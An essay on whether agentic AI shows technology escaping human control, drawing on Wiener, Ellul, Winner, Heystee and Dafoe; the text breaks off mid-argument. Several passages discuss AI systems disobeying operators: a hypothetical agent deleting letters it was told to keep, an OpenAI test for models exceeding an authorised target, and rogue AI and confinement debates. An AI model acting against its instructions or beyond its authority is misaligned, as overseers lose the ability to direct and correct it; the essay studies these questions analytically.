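# Does agentic AI show that technology escapes human control?

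## What it means for technology to escape human control

Writers on technology have argued for about seventy years over whether people steer it. Some hold that modern technology follows its own logic and that societies have to adapt to it. Others, many of them historians and sociologists, answer that people and institutions decide which machines to build and in what form. AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves are a new test case because they appear, more clearly than any earlier technology, to run without human direction. Whether they do depends on the meaning of "control", a word people use in several senses.

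### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and making choices without a person approving each one. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a message and waits for the next. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) illustrates the difference with a literature review. ChatGPT on its own does not count as an agent, but a system does if it takes a person's research question, searches for papers, filters them and summarises those that remain.

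A language model becomes an agent mostly through the software around it, called the harness, which runs the model in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the loop into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. An agent repairing a program, for example, reads the code, changes a line and runs the tests. If two of them fail, it tries something else, perhaps for hours. The people who set up the agent choose which tools and accounts it can use and how often it must stop for approval.

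Autonomy comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale that the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the levels of self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a system does one automated task and a person directly oversees the rest. At the highest, it does everything without oversight, and most of today's agents fall short of that. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, includes only systems that can, at a minimum, do most tasks independently while relying on a person for critical decisions. Autonomy also differs from capability. A company can closely supervise a brilliant agent or let a mediocre one act without oversight, and the mediocre one may well do more damage.

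METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides the usual measure of how much agents can do alone. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, often 50%. Length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, says that recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

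Progress is clearest on tasks with a checkable answer, such as code that has to pass its tests. Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on such work and those of a year earlier clearly below it (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, with figures from inside the AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33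 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

The question of control arises as soon as people hand over work that they do not watch, even if the tasks take less than a week, so the gap matters less than it might seem. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of the model, offers it for filling in forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software.

### What control is

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. Hoping to win a fair lottery doesn't count as control because the goal isn't within reach, and wanting the sun to rise doesn't count because it requires no action. They deliberately leave power over other things out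 of the definition, noting that a farmer may have a great harvest and still go hungry because he cannot cook.

The paper names four conditions for control, and a delivery company is one of its examples. The company must be able to set goals and to change them. If snow closes a road and forty parcels can no longer arrive by noon as planned, a company in control sends them by rail or tells the customers to expect them the next day. A company that keeps sending trucks into the snow has lost some control, even if its drivers follow every order.

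It also needs a working control loop, which means repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Scanners and customer complaints provide the information, dispatchers make the decisions, and the interventions are new routes, rules and bonuses. A failure in one part undermines the others, so even a dispatcher with excellent judgement will struggle to plan routes from last year's map.

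Control also requires capacity, or "requisite variety", a term from W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things). The company needs enough trucks, drivers and alternative routes to cope with whatever disturbs its plans, including December. Chin and colleagues count only what a system will do, not everything it can do, so ten spare trucks don't help if a company rule keeps them in the garage.

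Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole. A driver who wants to learn the guitar in the evenings is no problem, because that goal has no bearing on the company's. A driver who is paid a bonus per parcel might be a problem if he earns it faster by leaving parcels out in the rain.

There is a trade-off between capacity and alignment. A driver with wide discretion can get round a flooded bridge that no dispatcher knew about, but can also take the afternoon off. Requiring the driver to follow a fixed route prevents both. Chin and colleagues think that organisations have to keep adjusting this balance. Anybody who runs an AI agent faces the same problem more acutely, because agents are useful precisely because they work out for themselves how to do a task.

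On this account, control always belongs to somebody and applies at some level. A delivery company controls deliveries but has no say in how a driver takes a corner, and does not need one. The driver controls the truck but has almost no influence on prices. Chin and colleagues write this as a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" if a system s (whatever means somebody uses to pursue a goal) has a high chance of achieving goal g. Somebody controls g if the function returns "yes" for at least one system within their reach. This does not guarantee that they control another goal h, even when h is a sub-goal of g. For example, a shepherd can move a flock without being able to steer each sheep.

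Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never command it, so control of politics or public debate is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that by control they mean something very close to what these critics recommend instead, which is to observe how a system works and shape its conditions. That seems right, but it sets a rather low bar for control of whole societies and leaves open how often the steering has to succeed to count as control.

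Two levels of control matter most for AI. Control of a system is the ability of those who run it to direct, correct and stop it. Control of the course of technology is a society's ability to decide which technologies to build, in what form, and how far to use them. An engineer with an off switch may control a system, but controlling the course of AI would take laws, budgets and agreements between rivals, and it is much less clear who could do that. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of people swamping courts with fake evidence made by AI. The courts lose some control, even though every AI system involved may have done exactly what its user asked.

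### Three meanings of "out of control"

Someone who says AI is out of control may mean that a machine disobeys its operator, that nobody can choose the course of technology, or that people have come to want what the technology offers, so hardly anyone tries to steer it any more. Writers easily shift from one of these claims to another, but each can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent to handle its customer mail, and the agent deletes letters the firm told it to keep. The partners switch it off, rehire their clerks and lose no business. The agent acted against its instructions, but people still decided what to do with the technology, using the same standards as before.

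Now suppose the agent does everything right. The partners, like those at every other firm in town, would still rather have clerks, but the first firm to go back to them would lose clients to cheaper rivals, so none does. The partners can't get the outcome they all prefer, even though every machine does what it is told and nobody's wishes have changed.

In a last version, the agent again does everything right, and the firms' professional body votes each year on whether to bring the clerks back at every firm at once. The partners used to judge a firm by how well it knew its clients, but after some years with the agent they judge it by replies per hour, and they vote to keep the agent. They could have voted the other way, but the technology changed the standard by which they choose.

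This last case is awkward for the definition of control as setting and achieving goals, because the partners do both. Chin and colleagues partly answer this by counting it as a loss of control when people replace productive goals with unproductive ones, and they cite recommender systems that radicalise social media users. But somebody has to judge which goals are productive, and the partners would say that theirs are. The dispute depends partly on whether a change in what people want is a loss of control or a change of mind.

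Disobedience is the easiest of the three to test. OpenAI now checks whether its models go beyond an authorised target, using an evaluation it built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But the result of such a test does not settle the other two. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, argues that people who fear a future rogue AI overlook a technological society that is already out of control. By "out of control" Heystee means acting against human interests or purposes, with no obvious way to correct this. That definition covers both a single machine and an entire society, which makes the comparison striking but also risky, because a society can act against human purposes even when all its machines obey, and it may still be able to ban a machine that disobeys.

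### Wiener's warnings

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, was early to connect the idea of machines that disobey with the idea that no one steers the course of technology. In 1949 the New York Times asked him what the age of machines would be like. He wrote two drafts, but because of a series of mishaps the paper printed neither. A researcher found the essay in the MIT archives in 2012, and *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) presented excerpts in the Times the following year.

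In *The Machine Age*, Wiener (1949) wrote that earlier machines had replaced human muscle and that new ones would replace human judgement at all but fairly high levels. He added that such machines might learn, if they could rewrite their instructions based on their own performance. Each bit of independence people give a learning machine would then be "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". Wiener also feared what could happen without any defiance. Automatic factories could make the routine worker not worth hiring at any price, and if society went on valuing people as the factory system did, the result would be "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty".

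Eleven years later, Wiener (1960) described a working example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Checkers programs reviewed records of past games and changed how much weight they gave each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat their programmer. Wiener concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

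"Escape" is a strong word for what happened. The programmer could no longer foresee the moves, but he could still switch the machine off, and if he had wanted a program that played well, he had got one. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, he lost control of the moves but kept control of the result. Wiener was mainly concerned with cases where people lose control of the result too, and his argument for those rests on speed. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but if it acts faster than its operators can follow, their criticism comes too late to matter. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because no signal tells him where his limbs are. The operator has an off switch but lacks the information to know when to use it, which is a failure of sensing in the control loop.

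Wiener's simplest example is a bottle factory that its owner programs for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. People therefore need to be sure that the purpose they give a fast machine is the one they really have. Wiener did not think that better engineering would remove the difficulty altogether. People want a machine to be both intelligent and subservient, as slaveholders wanted a slave to be, and he thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible.

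In the last part of the article he turned from machines to science itself, where the time scales are reversed. A machine outruns its operator, but science moves so slowly, with fifty years counting as a day, that one scientist sees only a small piece of it. Even scientists who believe that their work serves human ends can only partly check that belief. He concluded that nobody may simply assume that faster use of new powers is better. He thought that choosing the course of science was hard and that people had to keep attempting it, but he did not claim that it was impossible.

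Wiener also hinted at the worry that technology could change what people want. He told U.S. News & World Report (1964) that if machines ever came to learn more than people, it would be "because we have ceased to learn", and he spoke of people who worship the machine and leave everything to it.

### The competing accounts

Wiener asked who steers technology as a whole but did not work out a theory of it. Other scholars have given four main answers. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, and Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, defend versions of the autonomous technology thesis, the claim that technology as a whole develops by its own logic and that human goals adjust to it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic competition selects which technologies and social arrangements survive. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker hold that social groups,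 with their own interests and interpretations, determine what form a technology takes. The historian Thomas Hughes argues that society shapes a technological system while it is young, but that the system increasingly shapes society once it is large and mature.

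## The autonomous technology argument of Ellul and Winner

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) calls it "vanity" to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical world people have built. Ellul was a professor at Bordeaux who had been a leader in the French Resistance, and his wartime record suggests he did not think all resistance pointless. The book appeared in French in 1954 and reached American readers after the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to a research centre in the United States. Its conclusion is very strong, and it depends almost entirely on what Ellul means by "technique".

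### What Ellul means by technique

A technique, in the general sense, is any operation that people carry out by a set method to reach a particular end, such as striking a flint to make a spark. Ellul defines modern technique more broadly, as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, for a given stage of development. It includes lathes, filing systems, pilots' training courses and advertising campaigns.

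Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, divides technique into physical technologies, organisations such as bureaucracies, and a habit of mind that looks for the best means to a goal. He places Ellul in the tradition of the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber thought that people act from tradition, values, feeling or calculation, usually in combination, and that calculation was becoming more important as bureaucracies replaced organisations built on kinship or religion. Ellul extends this analysis to machines and to "human techniques", such as propaganda, which organisations use to influence people's beliefs and wishes.

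People have always had techniques, so Ellul has to explain what changed. In earlier societies, as Heystee summarises him, people used techniques in only a few areas of life. They had few tools for each task and made little effort to perfect them, and new methods spread slowly because communities were closed. Methods therefore had to fit an existing way of life. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, several conditions came together: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society flexible enough to be reorganised, and a clear intention to improve technique.

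Ellul treats the rise of modern technology as a coincidence that might never have happened, whereas the philosopher Martin Heidegger saw it as the outcome of a destiny thousands of years old. Ellul doesn't think this accidental origin makes technology any easier to undo, and he spends little time on how it arose. George Grant, a Canadian philosopher who admired Ellul's *The Technological Society*, considered this neglect one of the book's main weaknesses.

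### The six features of modern technique

Ellul argues that people no longer choose between technical methods, even though engineers still pick the turbine and ministers still sign the contract. He calls this *automatism*. In his view, once people are looking for the most efficient method and have measured the candidates, they have nothing left to decide, just as no one decides whether four is greater than three. The human being becomes "a device for recording effects and results", he writes.

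A hospital director's choice between two timetables for the operating theatres can illustrate what Ellul means by "the one best way". Suppose the timetables cost the same and are equally safe, but one allows twelve operations a day and the other ten. The director prefers the second because it lets the surgeons eat lunch together, but she would struggle to justify to the board why two patients a day should wait longer for that. She picks the first, as would almost anyone else in her post, so it hardly matters who holds it. Nobody has forced her, and she will probably be pleased with the result.

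The argument's weak point is its measure, efficiency, which compares results with costs. No calculation can settle which results and costs to include. If the hospital counts how long its surgeons stay in their jobs, lunch might turn out to be the efficient choice. Ellul partly anticipates this in his last chapter, where he describes experts who notice that society has lost sight of its goals and try to find new ones by measuring human needs. They leave out whatever they cannot put into figures, so lunch would count only for its effect on staff retention. This is a shrewd description of how large organisations argue, but it describes only a tendency, since boards do overrule their accountants.

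*Self-augmentation* is Ellul's claim that technique grows out of its own results. When a technique succeeds, people apply it more widely, and each application leaves problems that they think only more technique can solve. Growth accelerates because one development sets off others in several fields, though Ellul grants that particular fields stall. Individual inventors matter little, since somebody else would soon have taken the same step.

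Heystee applies Ellul's argument to AI. On this view, engineers developed image recognition and language processing because earlier techniques had produced more data than people could handle, and neither curiosity nor money was the real cause. The claim about money is hard to accept, because a glut of data explains why such software would be useful but not why investors paid for it, or why they did so before funding other useful things.

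Ellul thinks people cannot keep the good uses of technology and drop the bad ones, as many hope to, because techniques form a single whole, a feature his translator calls *monism*. He also holds that a technique is itself a use. On this view, a man who runs over his neighbour with a car has stopped practising technique rather than misused it.

Ellul's main example of monism is atomic energy, where he says that researchers had to develop the bomb before they could develop nuclear power. But physicists in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, about two and a half years before the first bomb test, and Canada, Germany and Japan later built nuclear power stations without building bombs. Ellul could reply that the Chicago reactor was part of a bomb project and that the three countries drew on knowledge from other countries' weapons programmes. Both points are true, but they suggest that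 the link between the bomb and nuclear power had a political cause, the war.

The *necessary linking together of techniques* describes how this whole developed, with each technique creating a need for the next. Owners of faster machines needed better ways to sell what they made. Industry drew people into cities, and city life became tolerable only with urban planning and mass entertainment. Schools then had to train the workforce for all of it. Heystee finds the same links around AI. Software engineers already depend on mines and schools, and mining companies and schools will in turn come to depend on AI. This is probably the most convincing of the six features but also the least specific to Ellul, because an economist who thinks that people are firmly in charge could explain the same links by supply and demand.

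Ellul uses *universalism* to mean that technique has spread to almost every place and almost every part of life. Ports, ships and railways follow much the same standards everywhere, and even a novelist needs finance and telecommunications to reach readers. He concludes that differences between civilisations are now superficial. The review of *The Technological Society* in *Reason* objects that he dismisses even the differences between the United States and the Soviet Union on these grounds. Those differences mattered a great deal to people living in either country, and a theory that cannot account for them may leave out a good deal of human choice.

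The last item on the list is *autonomy*, which has a practical and a moral form. In the practical form, economics and politics depend on technical progress, but it does not depend on them. Ellul holds that the deeper cause of workers' move to the cities was the technical problem of distributing and consuming everything the factories made, rather than factory owners' desire to get rich. In the moral form, people judge technical matters only by technical standards and treat moral objections as irrelevant. In time, efficiency becomes their standard of right and wrong.

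Heystee observes that Ellul does little to prove autonomy separately, because he thinks it follows from the other features. His case for autonomy can therefore be no stronger than his case for those features. The example of the cities shows the difficulty, since greedy owners and a distribution problem would have produced much the same migration. Ellul gives no way to tell which came first.

### Whether Ellul leaves a way out

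In Ellul's account, few people feel oppressed. Schools train accountants and physicians who are glad to work efficiently, and films console those who find their jobs meaningless. But technology has lost its purpose. A century and a half ago, Ellul writes, people could say clearly enough what technology was for, while now they give up even comfort and hygiene for its sake. His example is the scientists living in the desert at Los Alamos, which is odd because people often put up with discomfort for a purpose they care about.

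Ellul's forecast is conditional, as Elwell points out, although critics called him a fatalist from the start and his remark about vanity can be read that way. In the foreword to the American edition, Ellul writes that if everyone goes on adapting without thinking, "the determinants will be transformed into inevitabilities". He holds that freedom consists in acting against such constraints, and he calls on each person to look for ways to do so. He offers no programme because he sees no solution in the existing social order, but he does not claim that nobody will ever find one.

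The two statements are still hard to reconcile, because if people can resist, then trying to guide technology is difficult but not vain. Elwell answers that Ellul writes as a sociologist about whole societies, and one person's acts are not visible at that scale. The reviewer John Coleman, whom Elwell discusses, thinks this overlooks that every social structure depends on people who accept it or at least go along with it, and that they can withdraw their consent together, as they do in revolutions. Elwell doubts that they will, because he thinks technological society offers most people too much for them to want a revolution. He puts more hope in repeated action on one issue at a time.

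### Winner's version

Langdon Winner studied at Berkeley during the protests of the 1960s, and in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he recalls a speaker there who told students to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine and make it stop. As its subtitle, *Technics-out-of-Control as a Theme in Political Thought*, suggests, much of the book examines what other people have believed about runaway technology, so readers can easily mistake a view Winner reports for one he holds.

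Winner starts with three beliefs that most people would call common sense: people know best what they have made, they firmly control it, and technology is neutral, so any good or harm depends on how they use it. Each is plausible. Makers know how their products fit together and can take them apart. They have a purpose in mind before they look for the means, so they seem to be in control from the start. Technology seems neutral because the same hammer can build a house or break a window.

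Winner considers these beliefs reasonable and does not declare them false, but he reports that many modern thinkers have come to doubt them. AI provides a new reason to doubt at least the first belief, since developers know how they trained a language model but often cannot say why it gave a particular answer.

In the introduction, Winner himself asserts that people have lost their bearings, that they think about technology with concepts that no longer fit, and that more data will not help. He mocks studies that trace the effects of "Technology X" and then conclude that mankind must now decide between good and evil, because they assume that mankind has some way of doing so. He also thinks that social scientists pay too much attention to the speed of change, since the problem would remain if nobody ever invented anything again. But he attributes the claim that technology rules all modern thought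 and activity to radical critics. Even his praise of Ellul is guarded. He credits Ellul with making people notice the techniques around them, but not with proving that nobody controls those techniques.

Winner also develops concepts of his own that don't require all of technology to form one whole. In *technological drift*, people adopt many technologies, each for its own narrow reason, and the combined effects go beyond what anyone foresaw or intended. A town might build a bypass, allow a supermarket beside it and take up online shopping, and then lose a high street that every resident would have voted to keep. This result was not inevitable, so drift is compatible with later correction.

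Winner uses the phrase *technological imperative* to mean that a technology works only under certain conditions, which people have to rearrange their surroundings to provide if they want it to work. Drivers, for example, need paved roads, petrol stations, insurance and traffic police. This meaning is more useful than the common one, that whatever engineers can build, somebody will build. The requirements are conditional, because a society without cars can do without petrol stations. But hardly anyone foresees all of them when the first car arrives, and by the time they become clear, giving up cars would mean rebuilding the towns.

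*Reverse adaptation* goes furthest. People adjust their ends to suit the means they already have, instead of choosing means to suit their ends. In the made-up example, the accountants came to judge their firm by its replies per hour because their agent was good at replying. Winner thought this had partly happened at his own university. Its leaders defined it as a mechanism for research, training and social service, which he saw as an example of what he calls "technological politics", the theory in which reverse adaptation plays a central part.

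Each of the three concepts can apply to some technologies and not others, so a historian can check them against cases such as cars or universities. Reverse adaptation is the hardest to establish, because people also change their standards when they learn something. Someone who washes clothes more often after buying a washing machine may have adjusted to the machine, or may always have wanted clean shirts. Showing reverse adaptation takes evidence of what people wanted beforehand and why they changed their minds. Winner's claims are weaker than Ellul's and therefore easier to defend.

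### Heystee on rogue AI

Heystee criticizes people who fear a future rogue AI for overlooking the present. This criticism depends on a distinction between "rogue" and "out of control". A rogue machine works against the people around it, and they know it. On Ellul's account, technique causes no such conflict because people learn to want what it offers. Heystee argues that technique is still out of control because human purposes no longer direct it.

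The argument's targets are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In Heystee's reading, they expect the danger to come from a particular machine, which is why Bostrom discusses physically confining it. But nobody can confine or switch off a society's pursuit of efficiency. Bostrom and the Center also believe that developers can steer AI towards its benefits and away from its dangers, whereas Ellul would expect calls for a pause to have little effect.

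Bostrom wants developers to build human values into AI carefully, which assumes that people chose those values freely. If people already value whatever is efficient because a technological society taught them to, then an AI that shares their values will also pursue efficiency, and people will consider it safe.

That is a real difficulty for anyone who hopes to align AI with what people want. But the larger argument has a gap. A society that is out of control in Heystee's sense works against its people, while Ellul's six features, if they hold, show at most that people did not deliberately choose their ends. Those ends might still be good for them, just as people's native languages are good for them even though they did not choose them. To close the gap, Heystee would need a standard of human interests that is independent of what people in a technological society say they want, and the article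 does not supply one.

It also makes the opponents look more naive than they are. Heystee acknowledges that the Center for AI Safety expects the pursuit of efficiency to shape AI even when that makes it less safe, so the Center does not think everything is under control until a machine rebels. Heystee also accepts that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence, and leaves experts to say how likely that is. A reader can take both rogue AI and the pursuit of efficiency seriously as dangers.

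### Does the thesis treat an abstraction as an actor?

In March 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* brought some two dozen experts to Santa Barbara to discuss technology. According to Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, one of them, the Jesuit priest and English professor Walter Ong, agreed with much of Ellul's essay but complained that Ellul turned technology into "a Frankenstein's monster". Reason is harsher and calls technique Ellul's "personal demon". It is easy to see why, since Ellul writes about technique as if it were a person, saying that it "tolerates no judgment from without".

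Heystee replies that this is only a way of writing. Technique does not exist apart from the people and machines that carry it out, and Ellul never thought it did. Where Ellul writes that technique does something, Heystee tries to say instead that people perform technical operations. This is reasonable in principle, since people can say "the traffic kept us from getting home" without thinking that traffic has intentions.

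When translated into terms of people, however, the sentence about judgement becomes the claim that those who make technical decisions never accept a moral objection as a reason. As a claim about behaviour, this is false, since many countries ban human cloning mainly on moral grounds. It may well be true that such objections usually fail, but that would fall far short of showing that technology is autonomous. Heystee admits that Ellul's language cannot always be avoided, especially in discussing autonomy, where the argument depends on it most.

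Once the thesis is restated with people making the choices, it also has to explain why so many of them, in such different places, keep choosing the efficient method. Ellul points to education, propaganda, and the fact that efficient methods work. Another explanation is competition, which would put anyone who chose differently at a disadvantage. The thesis needs some mechanism of this kind, because "technique" by itself only names the pattern without explaining what causes it.

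The breadth of Ellul's term "technique" makes this worse. Winner observes that social scientists cite Ellul's definition as a warning against defining terms too broadly. If technique includes machines, offices, schools, advertising and a way of thinking, then it is among the causes of almost anything that happens in a modern society.

### Could any observation count against it?

Ellul asked critics to judge his analysis by the facts and not by whether it depressed them. Elwell does this and argues that the theory has held up over seventy years. In his account, organisations have grown larger and more centralised, and they have much better means of watching and persuading people. Elwell also credits Ellul with foreseeing the polarisation of American politics.

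Some of these forecasts are impressive for a book written when computers filled rooms. But a forecast supports a theory only if rival theories predicted something else, and many people who think governments and owners steer technology also expected large organisations and more surveillance. Elwell credits the theory with explaining automation, alienation, drug abuse and fascism, among other things, and that range should make readers suspicious of it.

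The larger problem is that counterexamples can be explained away. If an old custom survives, Ellul can say that technique has not yet replaced it. He can call people who live inefficiently marginal, and a field that stops advancing an exception. When citizens organise against pollution, Elwell says that they too spread technique, because they call for regulation, planning and education. This is partly true, since a ban on a profitable chemical needs inspectors and forms, but the factory still has to stop making the chemical.

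Ellul's last chapter contains something close to a test of his argument. He discusses forecasts for the year 2000 that American and Soviet scientists had published in the French weekly *L'Express* in 1960. They expected routine trips to the moon, wholly synthetic food and a ban on natural reproduction, with artificial insemination to produce "the highest human types", none of which happened.

The forecasts were not Ellul's, so their failure doesn't refute him. The breeding scheme still bears on his thesis, because the method was available. Farmers had used artificial insemination on cattle for decades, yet no government imposed it on its citizens, presumably in large part because people found the idea repugnant. If a defender of Ellul answers that compulsory breeding would have been inefficient because it would have caused unrest, then any refusal to use a technique can be called efficient,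 and the thesis no longer rules anything out.

The argument can be rescued as a claim about frequency. When the most efficient method conflicts with something people value for other reasons, the method nearly always wins, and it wins more often over time. Lasting refusals that required a society to sacrifice something would count against this version, particularly if they became more common. So would evidence that research depends more on money and politics than on earlier discoveries. Heystee's remark about pauses then becomes a prediction that could fail, because a society that gave up a useful kind of AI for moral reasons, and kept to that decision, would be doing what Ellul thought almost impossible.

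### Does Ellul's autonomy need machines with goals?

Ellul knew about machines that pursue goals. He quotes the writer Pierre de Latil on machines with a built-in purpose, such as an automatic pilot that uses each departure from its course to correct the course. Ellul shows no alarm about these machines and calls them only "techniques of the second degree", instruments that help people cope with the instruments they already have.

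Ellul's thesis could be true even in a world of typewriters and adding machines, so long as people always chose the most efficient method. A disobedient AI agent is therefore poor evidence for it. An agent that deletes the wrong files is inefficient, and Ellul would expect the company to repair or replace it.

Ellul was more worried about the system that surrounds the machines than about the machines themselves. In his later book *The Technological System*, he lists "the absence of feedback" among the features of that system. On this view, technology as a whole lacks the kind of working control loop that Chin and colleagues describe and that an automatic pilot has.

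An obedient agent comes closer to what troubled him. In the hospital, a person still compared the two timetables, and she could have refused the better one, even if that made her look foolish to the board. If the hospital lets an agent compare the timetables and put the better one into effect, probably nobody will consider lunch before the timetable changes.

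## The argument that competition makes technology uncontrollable

A hospital can let its surgeons eat lunch together as long as it loses nothing by doing fewer operations. If patients and funding moved to a rival hospital that did two more a day, the board would probably end the lunches, even if every member hated the idea. Such competition could be the cause missing from Ellul's account, and it would affect even people who do not worship efficiency.

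Competition is central to Allan Dafoe's 2015 paper on technological determinism, the family of claims that technology follows its own path and strongly shapes society. Dafoe has since become director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which faces the kind of competition he described.

### What determinists claim

Dafoe complains that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss an opponent. He treats it as several separate claims. He went through them again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The mildest is that people can build their political aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, helped cavalry reach rioters. Somebody chose that design, so the claim leaves people in control, or at least those who commission the things that get built.

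Another claim is that existing systems are hard to change because people have invested money and skill in them. Once a city has spread out to suit drivers, its residents cannot easily go back to walking. Dafoe takes this claim seriously but suspects that writers exaggerate it, since the route a society took was often the most practical one from the start. He also includes Winner's point that new technologies keep having unintended effects, so accidents may shape history more than plans do.

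The strongest claim is that some trends continue for decades or centuries, whatever individuals do. Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths of economic growth within about ten years of the Second World War. Archaeologists who dig deeper usually find simpler societies. Dafoe also cites Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. This example is less convincing than it looks, because for many years chip companies published a shared roadmap with target dates, an unusually clear case of people agreeing on a course and following it.

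Scholars who doubt such trends tend to study technology up close, for example by reading an inventor's letters, where they find people arguing, guessing and changing their minds. Scholars who look for the trends tend to compare societies over a thousand years, and they find patterns that don't appear in the letters. Dafoe thinks that both can be right, each at their own scale. For example, the designers of early bicycles could have settled on another shape, but it is hard to believe that people would have kept travelling at walking pace forever.

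He compares the dispute to an imaginary science of waves. One school studies wind, and another studies what happens when people throw rocks into water. Then an eccentric notices that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead, but cannot explain how the Moon could pull water. The others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, though they could fairly ask for a mechanism.

### Dafoe's mechanism

Dafoe calls his mechanism military–economic adaptationism. People may adopt or refuse a technology for any reason, but every way of life needs resources. If one group uses a new technology to gain more of them, its neighbours must copy the technology or lose resources to that group. Eventually, most of the surviving societies use it, including some that never wanted to. Dafoe answers the well-known objection to determinism, that technology merely opens a door, by saying that "it's military–economic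 competition that forces us through".

He treats this as a special case of a wider theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which taste, culture and the natural environment also select what survives. Where military and economic pressure is weak, culture and local choices have more influence, and the historians who emphasise people's decisions will usually be right.

Competitive pressure can work without constant war because governments and companies try to work out in advance what would ruin them, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aircraft. Dafoe borrows the term "vicarious selection" for this. It makes the theory more realistic but also, as Dafoe admits, harder to test, because a government that builds missiles for fear of its rivals looks much like one that builds them for glory.

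He therefore looked for a society that had clearly resisted the pressure, and he chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Japan already had firearms when the shoguns took power in the early seventeenth century. By Dafoe's account, the government gathered the gunmakers in one place, paid them not to make guns, and preserved a feudal order with the samurai at the top. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and said he would return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers sent people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war.

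Dafoe exaggerates a little when he says that the Japanese lost the technology of guns. Gunsmiths went on making matchlocks throughout the period, and after a long peace at home their customers had little need for anything better. His main point still holds. Japan could neglect modern weapons only as long as the sea and its rivals' lack of interest protected it.

Dafoe takes another example from the historian Hughes. British towns ran their own small power stations, which suited the country's preference for local government. By Dafoe's account, this lasted until the pressure of war made it too costly, and Britain then moved to a national grid.

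Competition gives "efficient" the definite meaning it lacked in Ellul's work: a method is efficient if it helps a group win wars or attract customers. Dafoe's theory also implies that people can more easily refuse a technology on an island, in a monopoly or during a lasting peace than in a crowded market. He grants that military competition has declined in modern times. If he is right, technology has no logic of its own that overrides human wishes. Each rival finds it hard to refuse a technology because the others might adopt it, so together they could regain the choice if they found a way to commit to shared limits.

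### The case that autonomous agents are inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply similar reasoning to AI agents and reach a much stronger conclusion. They work at Mechanize, a company that sells automation and aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their interest in the conclusion does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully.

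According to this argument, humanity is like a stream running into a valley, and any barriers people put in the way only delay the water. On this view, nobody can really choose between agents that replace workers and tools that assist them, because agents will be so much more useful that somebody is bound to build them.

The essay argues that inventions arrive when their time has come, and it lists some that two people made at almost the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Dafoe similarly argues that researchers had some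 of the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make use of them, and that if they had missed those ideas, many students would have had the chance to find them later.

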